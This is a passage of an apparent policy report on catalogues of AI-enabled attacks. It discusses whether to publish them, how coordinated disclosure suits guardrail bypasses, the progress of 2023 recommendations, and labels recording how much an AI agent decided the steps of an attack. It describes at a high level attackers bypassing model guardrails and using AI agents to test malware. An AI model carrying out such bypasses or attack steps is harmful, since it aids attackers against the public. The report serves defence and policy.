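Perhaps the most useful missing exchange is between the developer and the victim. Each holds only part of the record of an attack, and none of these channels routinely combines the parts, so analysts have to guess how much the AI helped. A victim could send the developer the times of an intrusion and the network addresses involved, and the developer could search for matching accounts. That search would involve customers' records, so it needs clear legal limits.

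### Whether to publish catalogues

Ee and colleagues urged the owners of a catalogue of AI attacks to consider limiting public access, because attackers might gain more from it than defenders. This could happen if flaws in models are easy to exploit and hard to repair, or if an attack that uses a model, such as a biological attack, is much easier to carry out than to counter. They suggested sharing such material within a small group like the Forum.

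Attackers read what defenders publish. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a case from June in which someone used AI agents to find new techniques in security research, match them to known cybersecurity frameworks, and test malware against security products. This shows that a public catalogue can help an attacker organise the work, but not that the attacker learned anything from it, since the techniques came from the research.

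The main argument for publishing is that there are too many defenders for a closed group to admit. In a 2022 survey cited by MITRE (2026), more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK critical or very important to their security strategy. Most entries also come from public incidents, so withholding the catalogue would hide little from a competent attacker.

Anthropic's public Navigator is a possible compromise. It shows which techniques the banned users asked about, without details that could identify those users, and a count of techniques doesn't teach anyone how to perform one. For cyberattacks, it is probably best to publish tactics and techniques but restrict new working procedures, such as the exact wording of a guardrail bypass. For biological weapons, an attacker might learn which approach to try from even a list of techniques, so much more of the catalogue should stay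 private.

#### The comparison with software flaws

Ee and colleagues suggest learning from coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a patch, and the finder publishes the details after a delay. This works because the maker can usually fix the flaw, and publication then encourages users to install the update.

The same process suits ordinary flaws in AI products, such as the malicious link that could change OpenClaw's settings. It works less well for guardrail bypasses. A developer can train a model to resist a known bypass, but variations may still work, so users may still be at risk when the delay ends. The finder may also have to tell many companies. Ee and colleagues cite research in which attacks developed on open models also worked on closed ones from several developers. If people have downloaded a model's weights,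 its developer can't make them install a safer version.

Some attacks that use models can't be fixed by patching a product. If a model reveals a weakness in society's defences against disease, the remedy might be a vaccine or better screening by suppliers, either of which could take years. Publishing the method after a fixed delay would then expose it long before anyone could defend against it. The owner of a catalogue should release such details only once a defence works, and accept that some may never be safe to publish.

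### Progress on the 2023 recommendations

Ee and colleagues made three recommendations about threat-based work and named who might carry out each one.

| Recommendation | Proposed builder | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Expand ATLAS and reorganise it around AI | The Forum, MITRE or developers | Partly done: larger, but not reorganised |
| Build a shared catalogue of attacks using models | The Forum, MITRE or developers | Partly done for cyberattacks; no single catalogue |
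| Assess the ten most vulnerable national critical functions | CISA | Apparently not begun; related work paused |

#### An expanded ATLAS

MITRE has greatly expanded ATLAS, especially on agents, but has kept the layout that security teams know. Ee and colleagues wanted an additional version for machine-learning engineers, linked to ATT&CK. They suggested merging several tactics for gaining access and using "model theft" or "model replication" as a heading.

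This second version would take little work, because MITRE could file the same entries under new headings. New entries on bypassing guardrails would take more work but matter more, because a better layout wouldn't give engineers the missing material.

#### A catalogue of attacks using models

ATT&CK's new AI techniques and Anthropic's study mainly concern cyberattacks, but Ee and colleagues also had influence operations and weapons research in mind. Separate catalogues cover influence operations and fraud, but no public catalogue covers biological misuse. The Forum's members may have built part of one in private, as Ee and colleagues recommended for sensitive material, but that would not help defenders outside the Forum.

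#### National critical functions

National critical functions are activities so vital to the United States that their disruption would badly damage its security, economy or public health. The 55 functions include supplying water and distributing electricity. Ee and colleagues wanted the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to take up to ten of the most vulnerable functions and assess how badly each could suffer if the AI models it relies on fail or come under attack, and how exposed each is to attackers who use AI.

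They based their approach on a RAND study of how climate change could affect 27 of the functions by 2030, 2050 and 2100. For AI, they proposed looking only five to ten years ahead and updating the results every one or two years. Even that update schedule now looks slow, and a major new AI model should also trigger an update.

In January 2024, US federal agencies submitted assessments of AI risk for 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and one subsector. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that none of the assessments measured both how likely a harm was and how bad it would be. Without both estimates, no agency could fully match its defences to the risks. The agencies had only 90 days for the work, and their instructions left out some of the necessary steps.

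New sector assessments have since stopped. The Department of Homeland Security told GAO that the assessments must wait for a review of infrastructure policy under a March 2025 executive order. As of July 2026, the department expected to finish its improved guidance by 31 March 2027. A sector assessment also covers a narrower question than the one Ee and colleagues asked, because a function such as supplying water depends on electricity, communications and chemicals from other sectors.

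CISA's position is uncertain. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agency helped lead October's voluntary guidance on securing the environments where developers test models. But CISA is absent from public discussion of the White House's AI task force. Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that experts said the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

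Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit, wants the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA in charge of its cybersecurity. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) explains that this would give AI companies services such as real-time threat intelligence, though a former official expects agencies to fight over which of them leads. Designation would help protect AI companies, but someone would still have to assess how AI could affect the water supply.

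### The work that remains

#### A shared catalogue

A catalogue of attacks using models should describe whole cases as well as single techniques, and decide field by field who may read it.

| Field | What to record | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Actor and goal | The type of attacker and what they wanted | Public |
| Steps | The technique at each step, with the catalogue version | Public for cyberattacks; restricted for biological weapons |
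| The AI's part | What each model did and what people did themselves | Public |
| Uplift | What the attacker could not have done, or not so quickly, without AI | Public in summary |
| Safeguards | Which ones worked or failed, and the exact method of bypass | Results public; methods restricted |
| Victim's evidence | What the attack looked like in the victim's logs | Defenders at once; public later |
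| Confidence | Who investigated, and how sure they are | Public |

MITRE is the natural host for the public part and the Forum for the restricted part. The Forum's members should pay for most of it, since their products create the need and each would learn from the others' cases. The Forum could give access only to companies that contribute, since some might otherwise read the cases without adding any. MITRE should keep the final say over public entries, so that no company can pay to leave out an embarrassing case. MITRE already has this arrangement with the ATT&CK Advisory Council, formed in February, whose members include people from Google, Microsoft and CISA and can only give advice.

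#### Labels for autonomous attacks

The catalogue also needs a way to record who chose each step. An investigator could label every move from one step to the next in one of five ways: a person decided, a person approved the agent's choice, the agent decided alone, a fixed script ran, or nobody knows.

A simple percentage would lose some of this information. Suppose two attacks each have seven steps, and so six moves from one step to the next. In the first attack, the agent decides the first four moves and a person decides the last two. In the second, a person decides every third move. The agent decides four of the six moves in both attacks, but it completes five steps in a row without waiting for a person in the first and only three in the second. The longest such run is worth recording, along with the time it took.

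MITRE and Anthropic, which were already discussing changes to ATT&CK in June, could draft the labels at little cost. Filling them in will cost more, and developers should pay for that as part of their investigations. Two investigators could label the same case separately and compare their answers to check that everyone interprets the labels the same way.

#### Mappings to AI safeguards

A useful mapping from attacks to AI safeguards would include a test result for each pairing of attack and safeguard, along with the family of attacks tested, the attacker's access to the model, the number of attempts, and the date. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has the most experience with mappings and could build this one with funding from the Forum's members. The members already run many of the tests, so much of the money would go toward making the results comparable. An independent tester should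 repeat a sample of the tests, because the companies would otherwise be grading their own safeguards.

NIST could write the underlying list of safeguards, as it did for ordinary computer systems, but would need public money. The June executive order directs officials to look for existing grants for AI tools that find software flaws. It doesn't mention grants for catalogues or mappings, so Congress would probably have to provide the funds.

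#### An assessment of critical functions

Congress should also pay for the assessment of critical functions, because the public would get most of the benefit. The assessment need not wait for the policy review. Ee and colleagues named RAND and MITRE as alternatives to CISA, and a foundation could fund either to try the method on a single function. Water supply would be a good choice, since analysts could start from a real attack, the failed attempt on the Mexican utility.
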